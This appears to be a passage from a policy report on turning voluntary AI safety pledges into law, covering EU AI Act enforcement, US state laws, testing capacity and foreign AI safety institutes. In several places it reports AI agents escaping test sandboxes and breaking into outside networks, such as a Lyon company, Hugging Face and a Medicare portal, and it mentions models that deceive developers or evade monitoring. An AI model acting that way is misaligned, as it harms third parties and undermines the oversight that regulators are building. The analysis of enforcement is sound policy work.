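The full House does not appear to have voted on H.R. 9363. In late November, the Russian newspaper Vedomosti reported in *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) that, according to Obernolte, House Republicans still hoped to pass a summer AI bill before the new Congress meets on 3 January. The bill described in the article would give CAISI $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. Those figures match the Great American AI Act draft, not H.R. 9363, so it is unclear which text the Republicans would put to a vote.

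Any bill that has not passed both chambers by then lapses, and its sponsors have to reintroduce it. The unanimous committee vote suggests that a modest bill for the centre could find support under the new Democratic majorities. Democrats may want more than that, but Trump could veto a bill that made testing compulsory.

Without waiting for a law, more than two dozen House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in November, according to Lau and colleagues. When an AI system malfunctions, the members plan to use their contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies to find out why. The caucus cannot compel anyone to answer, but congressional committees can, and from January their Democratic chairs will be able to demand the August framework and the centre's unpublished assessments. The administration may resist handing over anything classified.

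## What more does a government need when pledges become law?

The European Union and several US states have made parts of the White House and Seoul pledges compulsory. In some places, a developer that ignores an official's questions or breaks its own safety framework now risks a fine. These duties also create work for public offices, which have to read the documents, handle the incident reports and prove breaches well enough to satisfy a court. The EU has the widest powers, but by early December 2026 it had formally used only the first of them.

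### From promise to duty in the EU

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and models released before then have until August 2027 to comply. Every developer must document its models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of models that may pose "systemic risk" have further duties. The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the dangers, including weapons, cyber attacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

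| Voluntary promise | EU rule for the most advanced models | New work for the AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| Keep risks below the company's own thresholds (Seoul) | Assess and reduce systemic risks | Judge whether the thresholds and safeguards are good enough |
| Consider outside evaluations "as appropriate" (Seoul) | Have outside experts test very capable models | Judge the experts' independence and methods |
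| Protect model weights (White House, 2023) | Keep the model secure | Examine security that the public cannot see |
| Work towards sharing information on attacks (White House, 2023) | Report serious incidents | Receive, rank and investigate the reports |

The Code of Practice is a voluntary guide to meeting these duties, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, names Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta did not sign, but the Act still binds it, so it has to show that it complies in some other way. The Commission has said it will trust signatories more and send other companies more requests for information. The code also saves the AI Office work, because documents that follow a common outline are easier to compare.

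Under the Act, a company no longer has the final say on whether a risk is acceptable. But the Act sets no numerical limit on risk, so officials who reject a company's threshold have to explain why it is too high.

### An enforcement case, step by step

Suppose a developer gives an AI agent internet access during a test, and the agent breaks into the network of a company in Lyon. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office, acting for the Commission, has been able to pursue such a case from the initial inquiry through to a fine.

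| Step | What the office can do | Whom it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Request (Article 91) | Demand documents and information by a deadline | Lawyers, and engineers who know which records exist |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | Test the model and examine its source code | Machine-learning researchers, cyber specialists and a secure place to work |
| Proceedings | Set out preliminary findings and consider the company's reply | Case lawyers, and testers who can defend their methods |
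| Measures (Article 93) | Require a fix, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | Security engineers, and people who know who relies on the model |
| Fine (Article 101) | Charge up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Accountants and litigators |

What the office learns depends largely on which records it requests. The company's incident report gives the company's version of events, while a request for every record of the test may produce tens of thousands of agent messages that nobody has time to read. An engineer who has run similar tests would know to ask for the agent's instructions, its network permissions and the alerts that staff received.

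If the answers are inadequate, or the office's scientific panel formally warns of a systemic risk, the office can evaluate the model itself. It may first discuss internal tests and safeguards with the company's staff. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, a separate regulation, in force since 10 August, covers how developers must provide access and how the Commission chooses independent experts. In the Lyon case, the experts would need the same version of the model, the same tools, and an imitation of the network for the agent to attack safely.

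Fining a company requires stronger evidence than issuing a public warning. The company can read the Commission's file and reply to the preliminary findings. If the agent attacked the imitation network in three of ten runs, the company's lawyers would point out how little ten runs can establish and look for mistakes in the set-up. The office therefore needs to keep better records than a body that only advises ministers, and may need to do more runs.

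Christoph explains that if a developer offers commitments to address a systemic risk, the Commission can make them legally binding and close the case. Many cases could end this way. To be useful, such a commitment would have to meet CFIUS's four tests, so somebody has to write it in terms an inspector can check, such as "block all outside connections during cyber tests and keep the logs for a year" rather than "improve containment".

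For some companies, a fine may matter less than losing access to the European market. A fine of 3% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue would be about $138 million, less than 2% of its operating loss that year. Alphabet, Google's parent company, could be fined more than €9 billion.

### The first requests

The Commission was already talking to OpenAI and Anthropic before its powers took effect. OpenAI had offered the Commission access to its newest model, while Anthropic had met officials but had not offered access, according to Blockport's *EU in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic over model access*.

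The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Two days later, Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers, describes the office's approach before August as very cooperative.

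Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of questions. One went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the office. By this account, most recipients were asked about copyright and transparency rather than catastrophic risk. The same office handles both, so officials who review training-data summaries have less time for safety reports.

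OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily given the office documents, but the office found them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to a Euronews report described in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). The cases concern the attack on Hugging Face and, separately, an Anthropic model's entry into three organisations during tests. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission sent both companies more specific questions in the autumn, asking how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

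Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told journalists in Lisbon that the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes her as saying that companies themselves are sometimes unaware of what their agents are doing. Developers cannot report incidents they have not noticed, so the office also needs reports from victims and the skill to connect them with developers' reports.

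In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. The Commission had not announced any penalty and said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the answers.

### Does the Act cover accidents during testing?

The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Lawyers told Euronews that this puts the summer's incidents outside the Commission's powers, but Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* cites Article 55, which requires developers of the riskiest models to deal with systemic risks from development as well as use.

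Both readings have some support in the text. The Commission's case is probably stronger for a model that was already on sale when the test went wrong, because the developer already had duties for it, than for one that customers had never used. If the lawyers are right about unreleased models, European officials would have legal powers over finished products but rely on pledges for the training and testing that come before them.

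Enforcement has been much slower than the US export controls on Fable. Almost five months after the attack on Hugging Face, the Commission had not opened proceedings, and OpenAI had since released GPT-6 Astra. But a company facing a European fine can see the evidence and reply, which Anthropic could not do in June. Christoph notes that when the Commission began enforcing its law on large online platforms in 2023, it opened cases within months but fined nobody in the first year. A frontier model can be obsolete by then, so powers to restrict a model or secure binding commitments will often be more useful than a fine.

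### The panel, the adviser and the contractors

The AI Office gets some of the expertise it needs from outside its staff. In June the European Commission appointed a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts for renewable two-year terms. According to the Commission, most work in universities and all have signed confidentiality declarations. The panel can formally alert the office to a systemic risk, and the office can appoint panel members to carry out evaluations. On 9 October the panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents, model monitoring, and self-improving AI systems.

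A panel of 60 experts who each gave two days a month alongside their other jobs would add the equivalent of six or seven full-time staff to a safety unit of about 40 people. The panel could review a test or question a company's reasoning, but an evaluation that takes weeks needs people who can leave their other work.

Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, has filled the post of lead scientific adviser, which had been vacant for at least a year. His work will include supporting model testing. The office has also invited bids for technical help with AI safety, including evaluating AI agents, according to the European Commission. It is unclear who won those contracts or how much of the work has begun.

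According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), the Commission is also building secure environments where it can test advanced models itself. Until these are ready, the office may have the right to examine a model but no safe place to run dangerous tests. AISI's accident in July shows that an ordinary sandbox with internet access is not enough.

### The US state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, turns the Seoul promise on safety frameworks into a legal duty. A frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for catastrophic risks and follow it. If it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. But the company still chooses its own thresholds, and the attorney general would need a technical expert to show that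 a model had crossed one.

Incident reports go to California's Office of Emergency Services, which also prepares for wildfires and earthquakes. Developers normally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if lives are in imminent danger. The office also receives summaries of the risks from developers' internal use of their models. To use these reports, an emergency agency needs at least a few people who can read a developer's logs.

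The law also defines an incident narrowly. Loss of control over a model generally counts only if it kills or injures someone, although a separate category covers models that dangerously deceive their own developers. The break-in at Australia's Medicare portal injured nobody, so a similar one in California might not be reportable.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, creates an office in the Department of Financial Services and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. The law lets the department charge large developers for the office's costs, as financial regulators commonly charge banks. This funding is steadier than CAISI's annual appropriation. The department has experienced investigators, but it will need AI specialists who would otherwise work for the companies it oversees.

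Illinois's SB 315 adds annual audits from 2028. Auditors would do much of the reading, but the state would still have to recognise a poor audit. Khan also warns that hardly any organisations are yet qualified to audit frontier AI. Two California bills introduced in 2025 address these problems differently. AB 1405 would have a state agency enrol AI auditors and take complaints about them, which is mostly administrative work. SB 813, as introduced, would let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify models. Approving these bodies would take the same technical judgement as licensing verifiers under the FRONTIER Act.

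| Authority | Main job | Source of money | Known hiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Supervise, test and fine developers of general-purpose models | EU funding | A safety unit of about 40, a lead adviser and a panel of 60 |
| California's emergency office and attorney general | Receive incident reports; take violations to court | State funding | Not clear |
| New York's Department of Financial Services | Oversee large developers and receive incident reports | Charges on developers | Not clear |

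OpenAI sees a "meaningful consensus" in the three states' laws, but Khan finds that these laws, the EU's code and the voluntary commitments share no definitions, thresholds or reporting formats. A developer may therefore have to describe the same incident in several ways, and each authority may receive only part of the information.

### A federal test with a deadline

In June 2026 OpenAI proposed a federal law under which CAISI would evaluate the most capable models before public release. The blueprint would let CAISI recommend safeguards but not block a release, and developers would have to publish the findings and their response. If CAISI missed the deadline because it lacked staff or equipment, the developer could release the model without penalty.

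In her analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan argues that a legal requirement to submit models for testing binds only "in proportion to CAISI's capacity". It is weakest when several models arrive at once and overload the testers. A developer can comply by handing over the model and waiting.

The earlier staffing estimate gives an idea of the effect. Suppose developers release 20 models a year at random times, each test takes 12 evaluators 30 days, and the deadline is also 30 days. A model that arrives while every team is busy then reaches the public without a full test. Telephone engineers faced the same problem with callers who found every line engaged, and the Erlang formula they used gives the share of models that miss out. If *c* is the number of teams and *a* is the average number of tests that would be under way if there were always a free team (20 × 30 ÷ 365,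 or 1.64), the share is:

(*aᶜ*/*c*!) ÷ (1 + *a* + *a*²/2! + … + *aᶜ*/*c*!)

| Teams | Evaluators on live tests | Models released without a full test | Number per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 62% | About 12 |
| 2 | 24 | 34% | About 7 |
| 3 | 36 | 16% | About 3 |
| 4 | 48 | 6% | About 1 |

Under the same law, an agency with one team would leave ten times as many models untested as an agency with four. In practice, an overloaded agency would probably shorten some tests instead of skipping them, so part of the loss would be in the quality of testing.

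Congress could choose a different rule for missed deadlines. Khan suggests a limited extension instead of automatic permission. An outright ban on releasing untested models would close the gap, but a single team can finish only about 12 tests a year, so the queue would grow by eight models annually. Because an understaffed agency would delay their releases, developers would have a strong reason to support a larger budget. Under OpenAI's rule, understaffing exposes the public to untested models and might benefit a developer in a hurry.

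OpenAI's proposal partly answers this objection, because the tests would become compulsory only once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity. But an agency can lose capacity after the law takes effect. CAISI lost two directors in 2026, and the proposal would let developers go ahead if such losses left its testers short-handed.

Anthropic has proposed a stricter system modelled on aviation, in which the government could block or reverse a release that failed its tests. A government with that power would need to be more confident in its test results, since a mistaken finding could keep a useful product off the market.

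OpenAI wants Congress to override state rules on frontier risks once a federal framework covers the same risks. Khan warns that Congress can cancel a state law in a day but would need years to put in place the tests, definitions and auditors to replace it. She cites a 2022 federal law on reporting cyber incidents, which four years later still had no settled definition of a reportable incident. If Congress overrode SB 53 before CAISI was ready, Californian officials would lose the incident reports they receive now and might get nothing to replace them for some time.

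### Do powers bring capacity with them?

Supporters of legislation can reply that a government should not wait until it has enough testers before passing a law. They can argue that once companies are legally required to answer officials' questions, officials learn more, ministers find it harder to refuse funding, and good candidates want to join because they can make a difference.

The evidence is strongest that governments need information. Before August, the AI Office requested it informally and received documents it considered inadequate. Since then it has sent formal questions to more than 30 companies, and the two it most wanted to hear from have replied. Virkkunen had told the European Parliament in advance that access to models would also become mandatory where necessary, according to Agence Europe. The office has also opened a confidential channel where whistleblowers can report,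 for example, a safety warning that managers ignored.

The case that legal powers bring in money and recruits is weaker. The EU expanded the AI Office around the date its powers began, but AISI, which has no legal powers, still has more technical staff than the office's safety unit has staff in total. A power to demand access could make the AI Office more attractive to researchers, but it cannot raise their salaries or let the office hire non-EU citizens.

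New York's charge on developers may be a better way to match a government's powers with the capacity to use them, because the same law creates the work and funds it. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that governing AI agents takes deep technical expertise and expensive institutions, which governments currently struggle to provide. Legislators could address this by writing into the law a minimum budget, special pay scales and a deadline for the testing body to be ready.

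### What a law adds to a pledge

The main advantage of legislation is that it applies to developers who would prefer not to take part. Mistral could miss the Seoul deadline for publishing a framework without any formal consequence, and Anthropic could drop its promise to pause by rewriting its own policy, but neither company can exempt itself from the AI Act. A law also sets a date, a recipient and a penalty, so officials no longer have to argue about what "as appropriate" means before they can ask for a document.

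Making pledges law does not settle how much risk is too much. Khan finds that OpenAI's proposal does not define "severe risk", although several of its duties depend on the term, and nobody has an accepted way to measure loss of control. In an open letter described by Uuk, The Future Society and other groups complain that the AI Act's most demanding duties still rest on what companies declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results independently.

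Enforcement also takes political will. Most of the leading developers are American, and President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target US companies. If the Commission restricts an American model, it has to be ready for a trade dispute as well as a court case. Its officials will find it easier to keep the restriction in place if they have tested the model themselves and can show other governments the results.

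## What have other governments built, and what can they share?

Most governments have neither the EU's legal powers nor a frontier developer at home. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Canada, France, India, Australia and China have each chosen or created a body for AI safety since 2024, often drawing on people who already worked for the state or universities. Unlike the British and American institutes, none of the eight appears to have published a pre-release test of a frontier model.

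### New institutes in Japan and South Korea

Japan founded its AI Safety Institute, J-AISI, in February 2024. Twelve ministries and agencies and five related organisations take part (J-AISI, 2026). The secretariat is housed in one of the five, the technology agency IPA. A council led by the Cabinet Office reviews government policy. The institute's executive director, Akiko Murakami, chairs the committee that oversees projects. She is also chief data officer of the insurance group Sompo.

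J-AISI has mainly produced guides and tools for businesses. In September 2025 it released free software and datasets for testing AI systems, and about ten companies then joined a task force to suggest improvements. J-AISI's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) still lists developing in-house evaluation capabilities as a future task.

Japan's AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) is small. An undated proposal from a committee of Japan's Liberal Democratic Party, AI・web3小委員会・デジタル社会推進本部, listed 31 staff, including people who also held posts elsewhere, and ¥380 million from a supplementary budget. That is about £1.9 million at the proposal's exchange rate, or 3% of the £66 million a year that Britain's AISI receives, although J-AISI may have had other income. Asia News Network's *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety* describes a plan to enlarge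 the institute.

Anthropic's Mythos made that plan more urgent. In July 2026 the cabinet revised its national AI plan to expand J-AISI substantially, with help from foreign agencies and developers, according to Jiji Press' *Japan strengthens AI cyber defences in revised national plan*. Asia Today's *日정부, AI 사이버공격 대비 강화…외국정부와 최신모델 평가 협력* reports that J-AISI would assess models' cyber capabilities and seek access to the newest ones. The government would use the results to press makers of IT products to fix weaknesses.

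South Korea opened its AI safety institute in November 2024 inside ETRI, a state-funded electronics research institute. The country's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, gives the safety institute a legal basis. The safety institute studies policy and evaluates models. In October 2026 it held its first joint technical workshop with J-AISI. *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that 30 people attended and that the Korean side presented its multimodal red-teaming, which means attacking a model with images or sound as well as text.

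### Units in existing bodies in Singapore, Canada and Australia

Singapore made its Digital Trust Centre the country's AI safety institute. The centre, based at a university, had received S$50 million (about US$37 million) to set up in 2022. CFG's *The global AI safety institute network, explained* found in 2024 that Singapore had already red-teamed a frontier model, while the EU's AI Office was still looking for a head of safety, so reusing an existing centre need not be slow. The centre has since written guidance on testing a complete AI system, including its tools and the setting where people use it, rather than the model alone.

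Canada's institute, launched in November 2024, belongs to the federal industry department and mainly supports research. The 2024 budget gave it C$50 million over five years, which is modest but more predictable than the American centre's annual appropriation. In 2026 it published a paper recommending that evaluators disclose a test's purpose and methods but keep weapons-related datasets and details of jailbreaks secret.

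Australia announced its AI safety institute in November 2025, with A$29.9 million in funding, and placed it in the industry department. Its job is to test AI systems, track new risks and advise regulators. Australian specialists had already joined international tests before the announcement. When an OpenAI agent broke into a Medicare portal, the institute found out four days after the country's cyber intelligence agency did, so it also needs a place in the government's incident procedures.

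### Networks of research bodies in France, India and China

France's institute, INESIA, has coordinated existing public bodies since early 2025, including the cybersecurity agency, the computer science institute Inria and the national measurement laboratory, LNE. It has no large staff of its own. Its output includes a 2026 paper on how evaluators should set priorities when money, time and access are short. Mistral is based in France, but the AI Office in Brussels holds the power to demand the company's safety documents under the AI Act.

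In January 2025, India announced a "hub and spoke" institute, in which the electronics and IT ministry funds work at universities and other partners. The institute has supported projects on detecting deepfakes and reducing bias, which matter to a country with many languages and few frontier developers. Officials would learn little from these projects about whether a new model can attack a power grid.

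The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025, links institutions such as Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. It represents Chinese research abroad but does not regulate companies. Its members publish under their own names. In July 2026, for example, the Shanghai laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI released a second version of their framework for managing frontier risks.

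Unlike the other seven, China has both several leading developers and legal power over them. Companies must register many public generative AI services with the internet regulator, which can examine them before launch. Those checks have mainly concerned content, so registration is not evidence that anyone has tested whether a model would help with biological weapons or try to escape control.

### Access through diplomacy

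Japan got access to Mythos through its finance ministry. Jiji Press' *Japan Seen Obtaining Access to Mythos AI Model Soon* (2026) reports that the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told his Japanese counterpart on 12 May that access would come within two weeks. By early June the government and some Japanese financial institutions had access, according to Asia News Network's *Japan given access to Anthropic’s Mythos to boost cyber defence* (2026).

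This access let Japan use a model unavailable to the public to look for weaknesses in its own systems. But it was customer access, and did not give J-AISI a version without safeguards or a say in a release. It was also fragile. A week later, the US export controls stopped foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models.

Britain has cooperated much more closely with the United States. In April 2024 the two governments signed a memorandum agreeing that their institutes would develop tests together, share information about models and exchange staff. Late that year the institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their release. The developers had agreed to take part, and each institute could compare its results with the other's.

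The agreement did not guarantee access. In September 2026, the White House asked for new models to be held back from British testers. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes the explanation "Because they're American companies". The following month, The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) cited a Telegraph report that the administration had withdrawn the request. The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied for the change. Asked how long the arrangement would last, he said that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit, *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*).

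If the best-funded testing institute can lose access for political reasons, a smaller one should not build its whole plan around early access.

### The international network

Ten members founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. India and China are not members.

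In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety" as the British and American institutes had done. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the new name reflects a focus on the science of testing, and Britain took over as coordinator. The narrower purpose may have helped keep the United States involved. NIST (2026), the American centre's parent agency, promised that the centre would keep advocating for US interests in the network.

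Members ran three joint tests in the first year.

| Exercise | Models | What members tested | What they learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | Academic knowledge, invented answers and performance in several languages | Small differences in method and in how a tester runs the model can change the results |
| First half of 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | More than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages, covering privacy, crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks | Safeguards varied by language and type of harm, and AI graders were not equally reliable in every language |
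| July 2025 | Several open and closed models | Whether agents leaked sensitive information, assisted fraud or could carry out cyber attacks | Lessons about how to test agents, with no ranking of the models |

The language exercise is the clearest example of what cooperation can add. It covered ten languages, including Kiswahili, Telugu, Farsi and Malay, and native speakers checked answers that an AI grader had also marked. No single institute could easily have found reviewers for all ten. A government whose citizens mainly speak Kiswahili would learn little from an English test if a model's safeguards were weaker in Kiswahili.

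All three exercises were rehearsals in which members used public benchmarks or newly translated prompts, mostly to find out whether institutes could repeat one another's work. The exercises gave members no early warning about an unreleased model.

The network's first shared guidance came out in July 2026. NAAIMES's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science Best Practice* (2026) covers automated tests of language models. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises the guidance on choosing a test, keeping results comparable, improving elicitation and recording what happened. A new institute could use it as a checklist for its first evaluations. The members plan to write more about agents next.

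The network's members have publicly shared methods, translated prompts and lessons from failed or inconsistent tests. They do not appear to have used the network to exchange unreleased models or confidential results about them. Access agreements with developers may forbid this, and the United States has little reason to share with all nine other members what it tells its closest allies.

### Grading 24 governments

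The broadest recent comparison of governments is *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, November 2026). Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh assessed 24 countries, including all eight discussed here, against 130 yes-or-no facts grouped into 22 indicators. They checked laws, official announcements and similar documents up to 31 August 2026. On each indicator, they gave every country one of five grades, from S at the top to D. They treated an S or an A as a sign of "relatively stable arrangements" and published no total scores or rankings.

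One indicator covers organisation, resources and implementation. To earn an S, a country needs a permanent body or post for AI governance, binding rules on the government's own use of AI, a dedicated budget, a published inspection, and evidence that officials acted on its recommendations. To earn an A, it needs the same body or post, the rules, and one further item such as funding, staff training or a public register. Only seven of the 24 countries earned an S or an A.

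| Area | Share of grades that were S or A | Weakest indicator (countries with S or A) |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions and organisation | 51% | Resources and implementation (7 of 24) |
| Monitoring and response | 44% | Registers of AI systems and audits of their activity (6) |
| International coordination and training | 41% | Cross-border alerts and joint exercises (7) |
| Verification and compliance | 36% | Incident and near-miss reporting (6) |
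| Technical safety and evaluation | 34% | Control over deployment (5) |
| Accountability | 27% | Data, supply chains and open-source models (5) |

Governments did best on work that officials can do with documents and meetings. Sixteen of the 24 governments earned a high grade for setting standards, but only six did for receiving incident reports. The low grades for incident reporting are consistent with what happened in 2026, when officials several times learned of a problem late or by chance. High-income countries did better overall, although countries with similar overall results had different strengths.

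The grades are weaker evidence of whether a government could handle a dangerous model. A country gets an S on safety research if it has a national institute or programme, dedicated funding, a published method for assessing risk and a recent report. J-AISI, with 31 staff, and Britain's AISI, with about 250, both seem to meet those conditions. A country can get an A on resources with staff training in place of a budget. A reporting channel counts even if staff check it only once a day.

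The study also credits countries with the work of their companies and universities. A developer's published red-teaming can raise its home country's grade on testing, even if no official could repeat the test. This makes sense for a study of national readiness, but it favours countries with frontier developers and makes the grades a weaker measure of state capacity. The grades can also understate state capacity, because governments keep some of their best work secret. The researchers acknowledge that failing to find evidence of an arrangement does not prove that it is missing.

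Some of the people and institutions behind the study also have ties to China, one of the countries it graded. Zeng Yi works at Renmin University and leads work at the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, while Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh is at Cambridge. The study's publisher, the World Internet Conference, is based in Beijing and grew out of an event organised by China's internet regulator. The writing group came from the conference and Chinese research institutions, and the contributors included Alibaba, Tencent, MiniMax and European experts. A safety benchmark from Zeng's institute is the kind of output that earns credit in the grading. Others can use the published criteria to check for bias, and the main findings do not favour any one country. Still, a second team should repeat the grading before anyone uses it to compare China with the United States.

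### What should a small government do?

Suppose a government without a frontier developer can pay for ten people. Under the earlier staffing estimate, four of them could form one evaluation team and run about six 30-day tests a year, too few to cover 20 new models in three risk areas. It would help to follow the French paper's advice and first ask which decision a test will inform and which result would change that decision, then start with a light test and go deeper only if it finds something.

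| Task | What the government can borrow | What it has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Testing released models | AISI's Inspect, J-AISI's software, the network's guidance | Local languages, laws and uses |
| Judging new dangers | Published results from larger institutes | People who know which national systems are exposed |
| Responding to incidents | Report forms and advice from other governments | A duty desk, contacts and authority to act |
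| Buying AI | Model contract clauses | Staff who can negotiate and enforce them |
| Testing before release | Methods and trained partners | Leverage over the developer |

Borrowing is easiest for the first two tasks, because the test software already exists and other governments can read AISI's result on Zero Energy for free. But a water ministry cannot learn from a foreign report whether its own pumps run on the kind of old software that the model attacked. A small team would probably learn more from checking that than from repeating the British test.

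The government can also download and test open-weight models without the developer's permission, and check how easily someone could remove their safeguards. It needs enough computing power and a secure place to run them. If a model proves dangerous, copies will already be in circulation, so the finding can help with defence but comes too late to stop the release.

Each country needs its own incident response because an attack may come while foreign experts are asleep. Staffing one seat around the clock takes about five of the ten people, before allowing for leave. The sensible course is to train the national cyber agency's existing duty staff to recognise an AI incident, and to keep one or two AI specialists on call. Computer Weekly's *Japan revises AI strategy amid frontier AI threats* (2026) describes a related approach, in which the revised plan combined a larger role for J-AISI with alerts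 to infrastructure operators and checks on important government systems.

Purchasing also needs local skill. A small country is a minor customer, so it should use its limited bargaining power to get notice of incidents and access to records, which are hard to get from anyone else.

To get access to an unreleased model, a version without safeguards or a developer's internal logs, a government needs law, trade, security ties or something the developer wants. Free software can't provide that access. The EU has a large market, and Japan had a finance minister who could raise the matter with the US treasury secretary. Most small governments have neither, so their best chance is to act together. Kenya, for example, can offer the network people who know Kiswahili and East African payment systems, and ask in return for an early warning when a larger institute finds a danger that affects Kenya. The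 larger institute would need the developer's consent to pass on confidential details, and should negotiate that consent when it signs the access agreement.
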